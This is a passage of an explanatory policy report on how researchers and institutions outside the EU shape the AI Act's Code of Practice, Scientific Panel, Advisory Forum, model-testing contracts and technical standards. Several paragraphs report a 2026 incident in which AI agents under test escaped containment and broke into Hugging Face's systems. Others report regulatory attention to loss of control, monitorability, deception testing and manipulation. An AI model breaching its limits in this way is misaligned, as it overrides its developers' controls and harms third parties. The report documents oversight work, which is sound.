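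More serious allegations concern the last months, when no new draft was public. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati) reported that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and shown the latest text only to them. Paul Nemitz had retired that year as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati worked on EU policy at The Future Society, a non-profit. Their article is an opinion piece and gives no source for the claim. Regnier's denial came two months earlier, so it does not address this claim. If they are right, some American companies knew more about the final text than almost all the European organisations that had followed the drafting for nine months.

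The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. These were the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several US providers, and the think tank's paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU bodies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, was more cautious, saying that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they might be a political problem. The consultants had a modest role, mainly organising meetings and summarising comments,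 but participants without access to the chairs depended on those summaries.

Signatories have since formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently, according to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*. A foreign company can therefore stay involved by signing. Academics and civil society groups have no equivalent right, because only providers can sign.

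### Was the procedure lawful?

The legal scholar Martin Ebers objected to the whole procedure in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). A regulation governs how European standards bodies write harmonised standards, but the drafters of the Code had only Article 56 of the AI Act, which says little more than that the AI Office may invite people to take part. Ebers expected the EU's highest court to treat the Code as part of EU law, so he argued that it needed proper procedural rules. Although he did not doubt the chairs' technical expertise, he complained that academics, many without legal training or experience of standard-setting, were leading the work, and noted that they included "some non-Europeans".

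The chairs presented their work to a working group of the European Parliament in December 2024 and met national experts through the AI Board, which also had to assess the final Code. A presentation is less than oversight, but Ebers overstated the case when he wrote four months later that the drafting went ahead without input from the Parliament or oversight by member states. The Act's instruction to consider international approaches would have been harder to follow without the non-Europeans, and the three members of the Parliament had been worried about too little international expertise.

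His argument also depended partly on the Commission's power to make the Code binding. Legislators have since removed that power, so how the drafters did their work now matters less.

The lack of procedural rules remains a problem, especially for people outside the EU. The Nairobi researcher could take part because the AI Office chose to make her eligible in its call. Under the AI Act, academics and independent experts "may support the process", but the Act doesn't specify which ones or from where. If the AI Office organises the drafting of a new code, it could invite the same range of people again or ask academics for an EU presence, as it did with civil society groups.

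## How can non-EU experts advise the EU's enforcers?

Experts from outside the EU can sit on the Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and can formally warn the office about a dangerous one. Nationals of third countries can hold at most 12 of the panel's 60 seats and currently hold 11. These members have the same vote as the others, whereas Norway has no vote on the AI Board. The panel began work only in June 2026, and there is no public sign that it has issued a formal warning.

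The Commission also has a larger Advisory Forum, with members from civil society, academia and industry. Its rules for outsiders are less clear.

### Who could apply for the Scientific Panel

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the AI Scientific Panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025 with *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) and closed them on 14 September.

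The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and a proven scientific impact on AI or the study of its effects. They also needed expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as testing what models can do, AI-assisted cyberattacks, or measuring the compute used in training. They did not need EU citizenship. Europeans had a small advantage because candidates could attach a statement from an EU or EEA EFTA public authority vouching for their expertise, and the call did not mention statements from other governments.

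More than 1,000 people applied to join the panel, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), where new member Judith Simon is a professor. At most 6% can have been appointed. The other qualified candidates went onto a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace members who leave.

The European Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Bertuzzi (2025) had reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's warnings to monitor models from August 2025 to August 2026, before the AI Office gained its full powers, but the panel had no members for the first ten of those twelve months.

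### How the nationality rule works

At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of an EU or EEA EFTA country, so a panel of 60 has at most 12 seats for nationals of other countries. Each of the 30 EU and EEA EFTA countries should have between one and three members, if a suitable candidate applies and the panel still covers the expertise it needs.

The European Commission lists each member under one nationality:

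| Nationality | Rule | Members |
|---|---|---|
| EU member states | One to three per country | 47, with at least one from each of the 27 |
| EEA EFTA states | One to three per country | 2, from Iceland and Norway |
| Third countries | At most 12 in total | 11 |

The eleven are Yoshua Bengio and Jassi Pannu from Canada, Miles Brundage and Michael Chen from the United States, Adam Gleave and Jacob Hilton from the United Kingdom, Cassidy Nelson from Australia, Zhijing Jin from China, Sahar Abdelnabi from Egypt, Vincent Lenders from Switzerland and Maksym Andriushchenko from Ukraine.

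Liechtenstein has nobody on the scientific panel, presumably because no suitable candidate applied. Switzerland counts as a third country because it is outside the EEA, though *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) mistakenly counts the Swiss as European rather than third-country experts.

No members come from Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia, Japan or South Korea. The researcher in Nairobi who could have helped to write the Code could also have applied for a seat if she had a PhD or similar experience. But she would have been competing for 12 seats with all the qualified applicants from the US, the UK, Canada, India and China.

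All 12 of those seats could legally go to Americans, because the regulation's limit of three members per country covers only EU and EEA EFTA countries. The Commission says it applied the limit to every country, and no third country has more than two members.

Nationality is a poor guide to where members work. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in Germany, announced the selection of Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Jin, who count as Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese. Three other members work at a single research centre at the University of Cambridge, in Britain, and count as Irish, Italian and Spanish. If the Commission had classified these six people by workplace instead of nationality, the first three would have counted as EU experts and the other three as non-EU experts.

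Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Irish member at Cambridge, chairs the panel. The members recommend a chair and vice-chair by majority vote, and the Commission appoints them. Neither post is reserved for EU nationals, though the vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, is Belgian.

The members advise the office that checks whether companies follow the Code. Four of them had been among the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs who wrote it: Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard.

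### Independence, secrecy and pay

Members serve renewable two-year terms as individuals. Under Article 68, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, they may not seek or take instructions from anyone. A British member therefore does not represent the United Kingdom or give its government a channel into the AI Office.

Members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of interests for the past five years, which covers jobs, consultancy, research funding and the interests of close relatives. A former employee of an AI company can still qualify. The independence rule is harder to meet for people who test models for a living, because their customers are often the companies that build the models.

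The European Commission pays panel members only when it appoints them to a task that the AI Office has requested. Each task can have a rapporteur, who leads it, and two contributors. Work that members start themselves, including preparing a formal warning, is unpaid. Travel costs are covered within budget limits, which helps members from Canada or Australia. The panel also meets online.

All members sign a confidentiality declaration and must follow the Commission's rules on classified information, but few will see a company's secrets. If a rapporteur needs documents from a provider, at least a third of the members, or 20 people, must first support the request. The AI Office then decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses. Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read what the provider sends.

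The AI Office has considerable control over the panel that advises it. It runs the panel's secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. The Commission also chooses who works on each task after consulting the chair, and may consider "security concerns" when it does, so a non-EU member could sit on the panel for two years without reading a confidential document.

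Experts without a seat may be able to give evidence. If at least three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing, on the public record, with outside stakeholders. The regulation sets no condition on where the witnesses come from.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's most important power is issuing qualified alerts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). It can issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk.

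If a Canadian panel member believes that a model trained with less than 10^25 operations is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, she can decide to prepare an alert without the AI Office's permission. Any member may do so at any time. Governments, companies and researchers outside the panel cannot start an alert, but they can send her their evidence.

She then has to persuade a majority of the whole panel, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. Even if all eleven third-country members agreed, they would need 20 more votes. The other 49 members could pass an alert without them.

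Under Article 90, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the alert must include a point of contact at the provider, a description of the facts and the panel's reasons for the alert. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. It sends the alert through a secure system and can later correct or withdraw it.

Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. It can ask for more information before the two weeks start. To act, it must first inform the AI Board. It can then demand documents from the provider, test the model or ask for changes to it. The Commission can also designate the model as one with systemic risk. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise on the measures.

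The AI Office can also close the alert without acting on it. The regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for doing so, though it must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents. The Office has to decide quickly after an alert, but it alone decides what to do.

The panel had probably not issued any qualified alerts by late November 2026. Neither the Commission's reports on the panel nor *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), part of a fortnightly series that covers the Act's enforcement, mentions one. An alert could have gone unpublished, because the regulation requires the panel's opinions and recommendations to be published, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but does not mention alerts by name.

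### What the panel has done so far

The panel's first known influence on enforcement came after a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped their developers' limits. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They discussed loss of control over models and two technical trends that could make it worse. The trends concerned "monitorability", meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

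Afterwards, members contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The Commission has not said which members suggested which questions, so the role of the eleven is unknown. Still, they belong to a panel that, within six months of its appointment, helped decide what two leading American developers had to explain to a regulator.

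The rest of the panel's work is at an early stage. At the panel's first in-person meeting, on 23 November, members were still working out the scope of their initial projects. These cover model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and social harms, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The AI Office set out where it wanted scientific help and invited members to propose their own topics.

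### Is the cap on non-EU nationals justified?

The regulation presents its nationality rules as a way to achieve "fair geographical representation" and recognises the value of diverse perspectives from third countries, but it does not explain why four-fifths is the right share. According to Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament and worked on the Act, the member states used the Commission's need for their approval of the regulation to press for national quotas.

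Some limit on non-EU experts is defensible. The panel can trigger action against a company, and Europeans live with the results, so it would be odd if people with no stake in the EU held most of the votes. But 31 seats would guarantee Europeans a majority. Accountability is also less of a concern because the panel only advises, while the Commission takes the decisions and has to defend them in court.

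Security is a more serious concern. Members may handle trade secrets and classified papers, and a foreign government could pressure its citizens to pass them on. The regulation already deals with much of this risk by restricting documents to at most three people, whom the Commission chooses. A quota adds little because it doesn't keep out nationals of any particular country, and an EU passport doesn't protect someone who lives and works abroad from pressure there. The main penalty the regulation names for a leak is dismissal, which works equally well regardless of nationality.

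Zenner argued for choosing the best people from anywhere, especially independent evaluators with direct experience of finding dangerous abilities in frontier models. He doubted that every small member state could supply an expert of that standard, and urged the Commission to use the exception that allows it to leave a country out. All 27 countries got a seat, but public information doesn't show whether this was because suitable candidates applied from each of them or because the Commission preferred not to offend anyone.

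The minimum of one member per country may restrict the choice of experts more than the cap on third-country members does. It reserves up to 30 of the 60 seats, one for each EU and EEA EFTA country, before candidates compete on expertise alone. The Commission also left one of the 12 third-country seats empty, which suggests that the cap was not excluding many outstanding candidates. However, the Commission may have wanted a margin, because the panel would exceed the cap if it lost a few Europeans and could not replace them.

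A comparison with the Code also suggests that the cap has had a modest effect. The AI Office chose the Code's thirteen chairs and vice-chairs without a quota, and three of them (23%) were third-country nationals, compared with 18% of the panel. Thirteen people are too few to prove much, but the AI Office evidently picked mostly Europeans even when no cap applied.

The cap also limits seats more than access to expertise, because the Commission can hire outside specialists under contract. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had already hired the American evaluator METR this way.

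The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from all regions, and Bengio, who co-chairs it, also sits on the EU panel. On 21 September, more than two weeks before the EU panel's special meeting, the UN panel published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which assesses the Hugging Face incident. But the UN panel is not backed by a regulator that can require OpenAI to answer questions. Governments are probably more willing to accept a wide range of nationalities on a panel that only publishes reports.

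The cap seems stricter than security or accountability requires, but the EU probably loses little expertise from North America and Britain, because many EU nationals work on frontier models there. The cap mainly disadvantages researchers from countries such as India, Brazil and Kenya, who have to compete for the same few seats as applicants from the world's leading AI centres. Raising it would not guarantee them a place, because the Commission could give the extra seats to Americans.

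### The Advisory Forum

The Advisory Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board on all of the AI Act, including technical standards and practical problems in applying the law. Its 174 members came from more than 700 applications, so applicants had much better odds than those who applied to the Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission, members serve two-year terms, renewable once, and write opinions when the Commission or the Board asks for them. The Forum cannot issue qualified alerts.

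The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do the three organisations that write European technical standards. The AI Office can also invite other stakeholders as observers.

The Commission does not appear to have published any rule that excludes organisations from outside the EU, or any quota like the panel's, though it did aim for geographical balance when it chose members. A foreign organisation with a European branch is in a stronger position than one without. One of the two co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, comes from the European arm, in Brussels, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group. It is less clear whether a group with no presence in the EU could become a member, and an invitation to observe may be more realistic.

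The Forum elected Lázaro Cabrera at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, together with Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata, who represents commercial members. The AI Office reported on its enforcement work and on recent AI incidents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Members then split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents, the two topics the Office was considering asking for advice on. Advice on agents could bring the Forum closer to frontier models, since agents caused the incidents that the Scientific Panel has been examining.

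## How can non-EU researchers contribute to model testing and technical standards?

People outside the EU already do much of the testing. The Code lets providers use external evaluators from any country, and an American non-profit leads the AI Office's project on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Jobs at the AI Office are harder to get because EU staff must normally be EU citizens.

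Some non-EU countries have a more formal role in technical standards. The United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and four others are full members of the European standards bodies. However, there still appears to be no harmonised standard for general-purpose models, so membership has had little effect on frontier developers.

### When must a provider use outside testers?

Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter must have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model with systemic risk before releasing it. The chapter allows two exceptions.

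A provider can skip external testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed the full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the provider must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a model that sets records in virology or hacking should not.

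The other exception is for providers that can't find a qualified evaluator despite starting their search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. They may then release the model, but must treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when they decide whether its risks are acceptable, and justify the gap to the AI Office. Providers could abuse this exception by not searching seriously, but they could hardly claim that nobody was available if a qualified team outside the EU, such as one in Seoul, had answered the call.

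Martin Ebers argued in Verfassungsblog that an earlier draft of this duty went beyond the AI Act, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing but not outside testers. He has a point, since the Act's recitals mention external testing only "as appropriate". But a company that objects doesn't have to sign the Code, so much of the demand for evaluators' work depends on companies remaining signatories.

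### Who qualifies, and what access do they get?

An external evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets it sees. The chapter gives examples of relevant expertise for testing teams in general, such as having a PhD, having developed a widely used test method, or having worked in the field for three years.

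None of these conditions concerns nationality or location, but security checks could still favour evaluators from some countries. Signatories must run background checks on contractors, including external evaluators, who might be able to read or change a model's unreleased parameters. A Californian company may find it easier to check someone in San Francisco than someone in Nairobi. The provider also chooses the evaluator, although it must explain its choice to the AI Office.

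Before release, evaluators should get the same kind of access as the provider's own testers. Depending on the test, this can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. That last version matters because refusals may hide how much a model could help with dangerous requests. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, and the provider must also supply enough computing power and engineering support.

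After releasing a model, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market, that version's reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish the criteria for choosing applicants. They can provide access over the internet or only at their own premises, which doesn't suit a distant university. They don't have to provide this access for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

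Samwald and colleagues also protect these researchers from retaliation. A signatory may not sue them or block their accounts because of their tests or published findings, provided that they:

- don't deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- don't deliberately access or misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law;
- don't use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
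- don't use their findings to threaten anyone; and
- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks) unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The company also may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without their permission.

The protection appears to cover only evaluators the company has given access to, so a researcher who tests a public chatbot on her own initiative may not be covered. Even an evaluator with access has no contract with the EU, so she would probably have to complain to the AI Office if the company broke its promise.

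A good test by a team in London or Montreal can inform EU supervision even if the team never deals with an EU official. A model's provider must include available reports from its external pre-release evaluators in the file it sends to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain whether and how their input affected the decision to release. The evaluators keep control over publication.

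### Which outsiders already test these models?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began. According to the system card, the company's published account of the model's testing, California-based METR examined whether the model could act autonomously in dangerous ways, and London-based Apollo Research tested it for deception. OpenAI had signed the Code, but this is weak evidence that the Code led to this testing, because leading developers had used both organisations before it existed.

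Universities can also build tests without a developer's invitation. In 2024, ETH Zurich in Switzerland helped turn the AI Act's broad requirements into a test suite. The team ran it on models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, according to *ETH Zurich INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI Launch the First EU AI Act*. The Commission welcomed the suite as "a first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements, but that didn't make it an official test.

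Chinese researchers have contributed less directly. PanEval, a European open-source project for testing general-purpose models, builds on a framework from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse PanEval*. Researchers who would struggle to get a contract or a security clearance can still contribute through open-source tools.

### Who tests models for the AI Office?

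Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself when a provider's documents aren't enough to show whether it is complying, or when the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These experts must meet the same standards of expertise and independence as members of the Scientific Panel, but the panel's nationality quota doesn't apply to them.

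In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total at €9.08 million, while licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing of the July notice, gave an estimate of €9.33 million. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, broke down the lower figure:

| Lot | Subject | Budget |
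|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Risks to society, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notice sets out similar tasks for the contractors on the first five lots. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and when the risk becomes serious. They then adapt public tests and build new ones that only the Commission can use, which stops companies from training their models to pass them. They also brief the Office on new developments and run more complex tests on request, such as measuring how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

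FAR.AI, a non-profit research group based in Berkeley, California, leads the consortium that won Lot 1. Its partners are the American biosecurity organisation SecureBio and France's SaferAI. The subcontractors include GovAI, a British research centre, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Over three years, the consortium will develop risk scenarios and tests, and will assess frontier models. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on Lot 4, where it will try to provoke manipulative behaviour in models. Its co-founder, Adam Gleave, sits on the Scientific Panel, so the AI Office gets advice and testing from some of the same people.

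SecureBio will contribute existing tests (including its Virology Capabilities Test), write new ones, and compare models' results with those of human experts (SecureBio, 2026). It had already won a contract for similar work from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US and the EU may therefore measure biological risk in partly the same way without having agreed to.

Lot 5 went to a more European group. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) names mostly Dutch and German partners, along with academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis, a consultancy, had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code. The Lot 5 work runs until the end of 2028.

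### What decides whether a foreign bidder is eligible?

EU bodies often open contracts to bidders based in the EU or in countries that have a procurement agreement with it. The EU's fundamental rights agency used this rule for a small contract on AI (FRA, 2025). The main agreement of this kind is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose parties include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, but not China, India or Kenya. The agreement covers only the types of contract that each party has agreed to open.

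The AI Office's tender may have had a similar rule. SamuelK, who works in EU procurement, commented under the post on the tender's budget that eligibility depended on a bidder's country but that subcontractors were exempt. The comment relied on a chatbot's summary of the tender, so it is poor evidence for the exact rule. But an American organisation leads one lot, so the EU evidently doesn't reserve this work for Europeans.

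Other EU contracts have different lists of eligible countries. The European Commission's €1.5 million *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* was open to nationals of Albania, Iceland, Moldova and the Falkland Islands, but not Canada or Japan, according to a tender database. Research groups therefore have to check each call, and finding an eligible partner may matter more than writing a strong proposal.

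### Can outsiders write studies for the AI Office or join its staff?

The AI Office also publishes studies on how to apply the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) covers Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It analyses the legal text, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a checklist.

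Such a study doesn't change the law, but a company unsure how to organise its risk management could well treat the checklist as a guide to what the AI Office expects. The catalogue entry credits only the Commission's technology department, so it doesn't show whether an outside researcher wrote the study or what nationality rule applied.

The rules for staff are clearer and stricter. EU institutions normally hire only citizens of member states, although they can authorise exceptions. Eligibility depends on people's citizenship rather than where they work, so an American working in Rome generally doesn't qualify. A post at a foreign university doesn't by itself rule someone out. Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, became the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser and supports its assessment of general-purpose models.

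By mid-2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*. A year earlier, the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit alone. Their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cited the UK AI Security Institute as a model. The UK institute sends recruiters to California, pays technical staff well above the usual government rates and hires quickly. Even if the EU did the same, it would still be unable to hire most Americans and Britons, so outside contracts matter more to the AI Office than they would to an agency that could hire people of any nationality.

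### Who can get EU research money?

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, can fund longer-term research on AI testing. Countries outside the EU can "associate" to it, which means they pay in and their researchers compete for funding on much the same terms as EU researchers. Some countries associate only to Pillar II, which funds joint international projects on subjects such as health, climate and digital technology, including AI.

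| Country | Position in Horizon Europe |
|---|---|
| Norway and Iceland | Associated to the whole programme |
| United Kingdom | Associated since 2024 to almost the whole programme |
| Switzerland | Associated since 2025, after several years with limited access |
| Canada | Associated to Pillar II since 2024 |
| South Korea | Associated to Pillar II since 2025 |
| United States | Not associated; participants usually pay their own costs |
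| Kenya | Not associated, but participants can normally receive EU funding |

A university in Nairobi can be easier to include in a project than Stanford because Horizon Europe automatically funds participants from many low- and middle-income countries. The Nairobi university still needs European partners for most joint projects. A Canadian university can be a funded partner in a project on testing language models, but it can't host one of the European Research Council's large individual grants, which belong to Pillar I.

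Association doesn't guarantee access to every AI project. The law behind Horizon Europe lets the Commission limit a call to EU members, or to EU members and selected associated countries, to protect the EU's strategic assets, autonomy or security. The Commission has used this power mainly in fields such as quantum computing and space, where it has shut even close partners out of some calls. The Commission also bars organisations based in China from "innovation actions", projects close to the market.

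Digital Europe, a separate programme from Horizon Europe, funded the AI Office's testing tender, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The United Kingdom joined Horizon Europe but not Digital Europe, yet GovAI and Oxford academics work on the resulting contracts. Horizon association, then, helps build expertise and contacts but isn't required for work on enforcement.

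### How do European technical standards work?

Harmonised standards could eventually serve much of the Code's purpose, and companies that follow them would also gain a presumption of conformity. Companies may choose their own technical solutions, but Ebers noted that they usually follow the standards because proving compliance another way costs more.

The process starts when the Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard. For AI, CEN, which covers most industries, and CENELEC, which covers electrical technology, work through a joint committee called JTC 21, whose secretariat is at the Danish standards body. Each national standards body sets up a "mirror committee" of companies, academics and others, and sends experts to the working groups that draft the text. The national bodies comment on the draft and later vote on it. If they approve it, the Commission checks it against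 the law and decides whether to publish its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only after the reference is published.

CEN and CENELEC are not EU institutions, and seven non-EU countries are full members: the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland, Türkiye, Serbia and North Macedonia. A British academic can therefore help draft a European standard by joining the AI committee at BSI, the British standards body. American companies can join national committees through their European subsidiaries. An independent researcher in Canada or Kenya has no comparable national route into JTC 21.

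In the normal voting system, a standard passes if at least 55% of the national bodies that vote support it and the supporters' countries have at least 65% of the voting countries' combined population. Abstentions don't count. The population requirement gives Türkiye and the United Kingdom considerable weight and Iceland very little.

But a 2022 EU law limits the non-EU members' power over the standards that matter most here. When the Commission requests a standard, only the national bodies that EU law recognises can decide to accept the request, start the work and adopt the text. The law was meant to keep control within the EU and EEA. British, Swiss and Turkish experts can still argue over the wording of a harmonised standard for the AI Act, but their countries' votes should not decide whether it passes.

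### How do texts move between Europe and the rest of the world?

Non-EU researchers can take part more widely through ISO and IEC, the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, has an American secretariat and gives each participating country one vote, so China's or Kenya's vote counts as much as Germany's.

Long-standing agreements let the European and international standards bodies develop a text together and vote on it in parallel, or let the European bodies adopt a finished international standard. The European bodies adopted the international standard on AI terminology, so experts from outside Europe wrote some of the definitions that European committees now use.

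European standards bodies don't adopt every international standard. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard on managing AI, helps an organisation manage its own objectives and risks. The AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so JTC 21 began work on a separate European standard for quality management. Outsiders who want to influence the EU through ISO therefore have to draft standards that also fit the Act.

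Non-EU researchers can also contribute through ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which companies and other organisations from outside Europe can join directly. In 2025, ETSI published a technical specification based on a code of practice on AI cybersecurity that the British government had submitted. Following the specification does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

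### Where do standards for general-purpose models stand?

Nearly all the visible standards work concerns high-risk AI systems rather than general-purpose models. The Commission's main standardisation request for the AI Act, renewed in 2025, covers those high-risk systems. Even that work ran late, and the lack of finished standards was a main reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules.

In April 2025, Ebers described European and international discussions on standards for general-purpose models as early and mostly informal. The European Commission has since listed an AI Board report on what future standardisation requests might contain. The report draws on a survey of national delegations, which consulted researchers and industry in their own countries. Norway, as an observer, can follow the sub-group that wrote it. The Commission does not appear to have formally requested a full standard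 on frontier model safety, and a standard would probably take years after such a request.

Samwald and colleagues accept that signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the same ground as the Code's Safety and Security chapter. They also cite a report by RAND, an American think tank, on protecting model weights as an example of guidance that companies can compare their security against. A respected method from outside Europe can therefore affect how a company applies the Code before any European committee adopts it.

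So far, outsiders have had more influence over frontier rules through the Code than through standards, because the Code already exists and two Canadians helped to lead its safety chapter. If a harmonised standard were developed, British and Swiss experts would regularly take part in the drafting through their national standards bodies. Academics in Canada, the United States or Kenya would lose the direct access that the Code gave them and would have to work through ISO or persuade a European delegation to take up their text.

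## How do non-EU governments and safety institutes work with the AI Office?

Foreign governments and the AI Office work together mainly on how to test models, and share much less of what companies disclose. The Office represents the EU in a ten-member network of testing bodies, and the Commission has its own agreements on AI with several governments. The agreement with Singapore goes furthest on testing. The AI Act also lets the Commission pass companies' confidential information to foreign regulators, but only under a confidentiality arrangement. There is no public sign of such an arrangement for frontier models.

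### The network of safety institutes

Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. France has a seat separate from the EU's because it has its own institute. China and India are not members.

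The AI Office is an unusual member because it enforces a law. Most of the others study and test models but can't order a company to do anything.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably also played a part. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year, and a US government that opposes international rules can more easily accept a group that only measures things. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, wrote that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests"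 in the network.

The narrower aim still suits the AI Office, which needs reliable tests. But even if the network agrees on how to measure a risk, the Office has to judge without the network's help how much of that risk to accept.

### What the joint tests found

Between November 2024 and July 2025, members tested models together three times.

| Date | What they tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
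| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change a model's score |
| February 2025 | The safeguards of two open-weight models, in ten languages | Safeguards varied by language, and automated graders didn't always agree with human ones |
| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Methods for testing agents were immature, so the teams compared methods more than models |

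A group like this can run tests that one institute can't, such as the second exercise. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, then checked whether the models still refused harmful requests. Singapore led the work, and the EU and Kenya took part. The EU has 24 official languages, so a safeguard that works only in English is a practical problem for its regulator.

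These exercises used models that were already available, and the teams could run them without seeing company secrets. That made cooperation easy, but it also makes the joint tests weak evidence of whether members would share results on an unreleased model.

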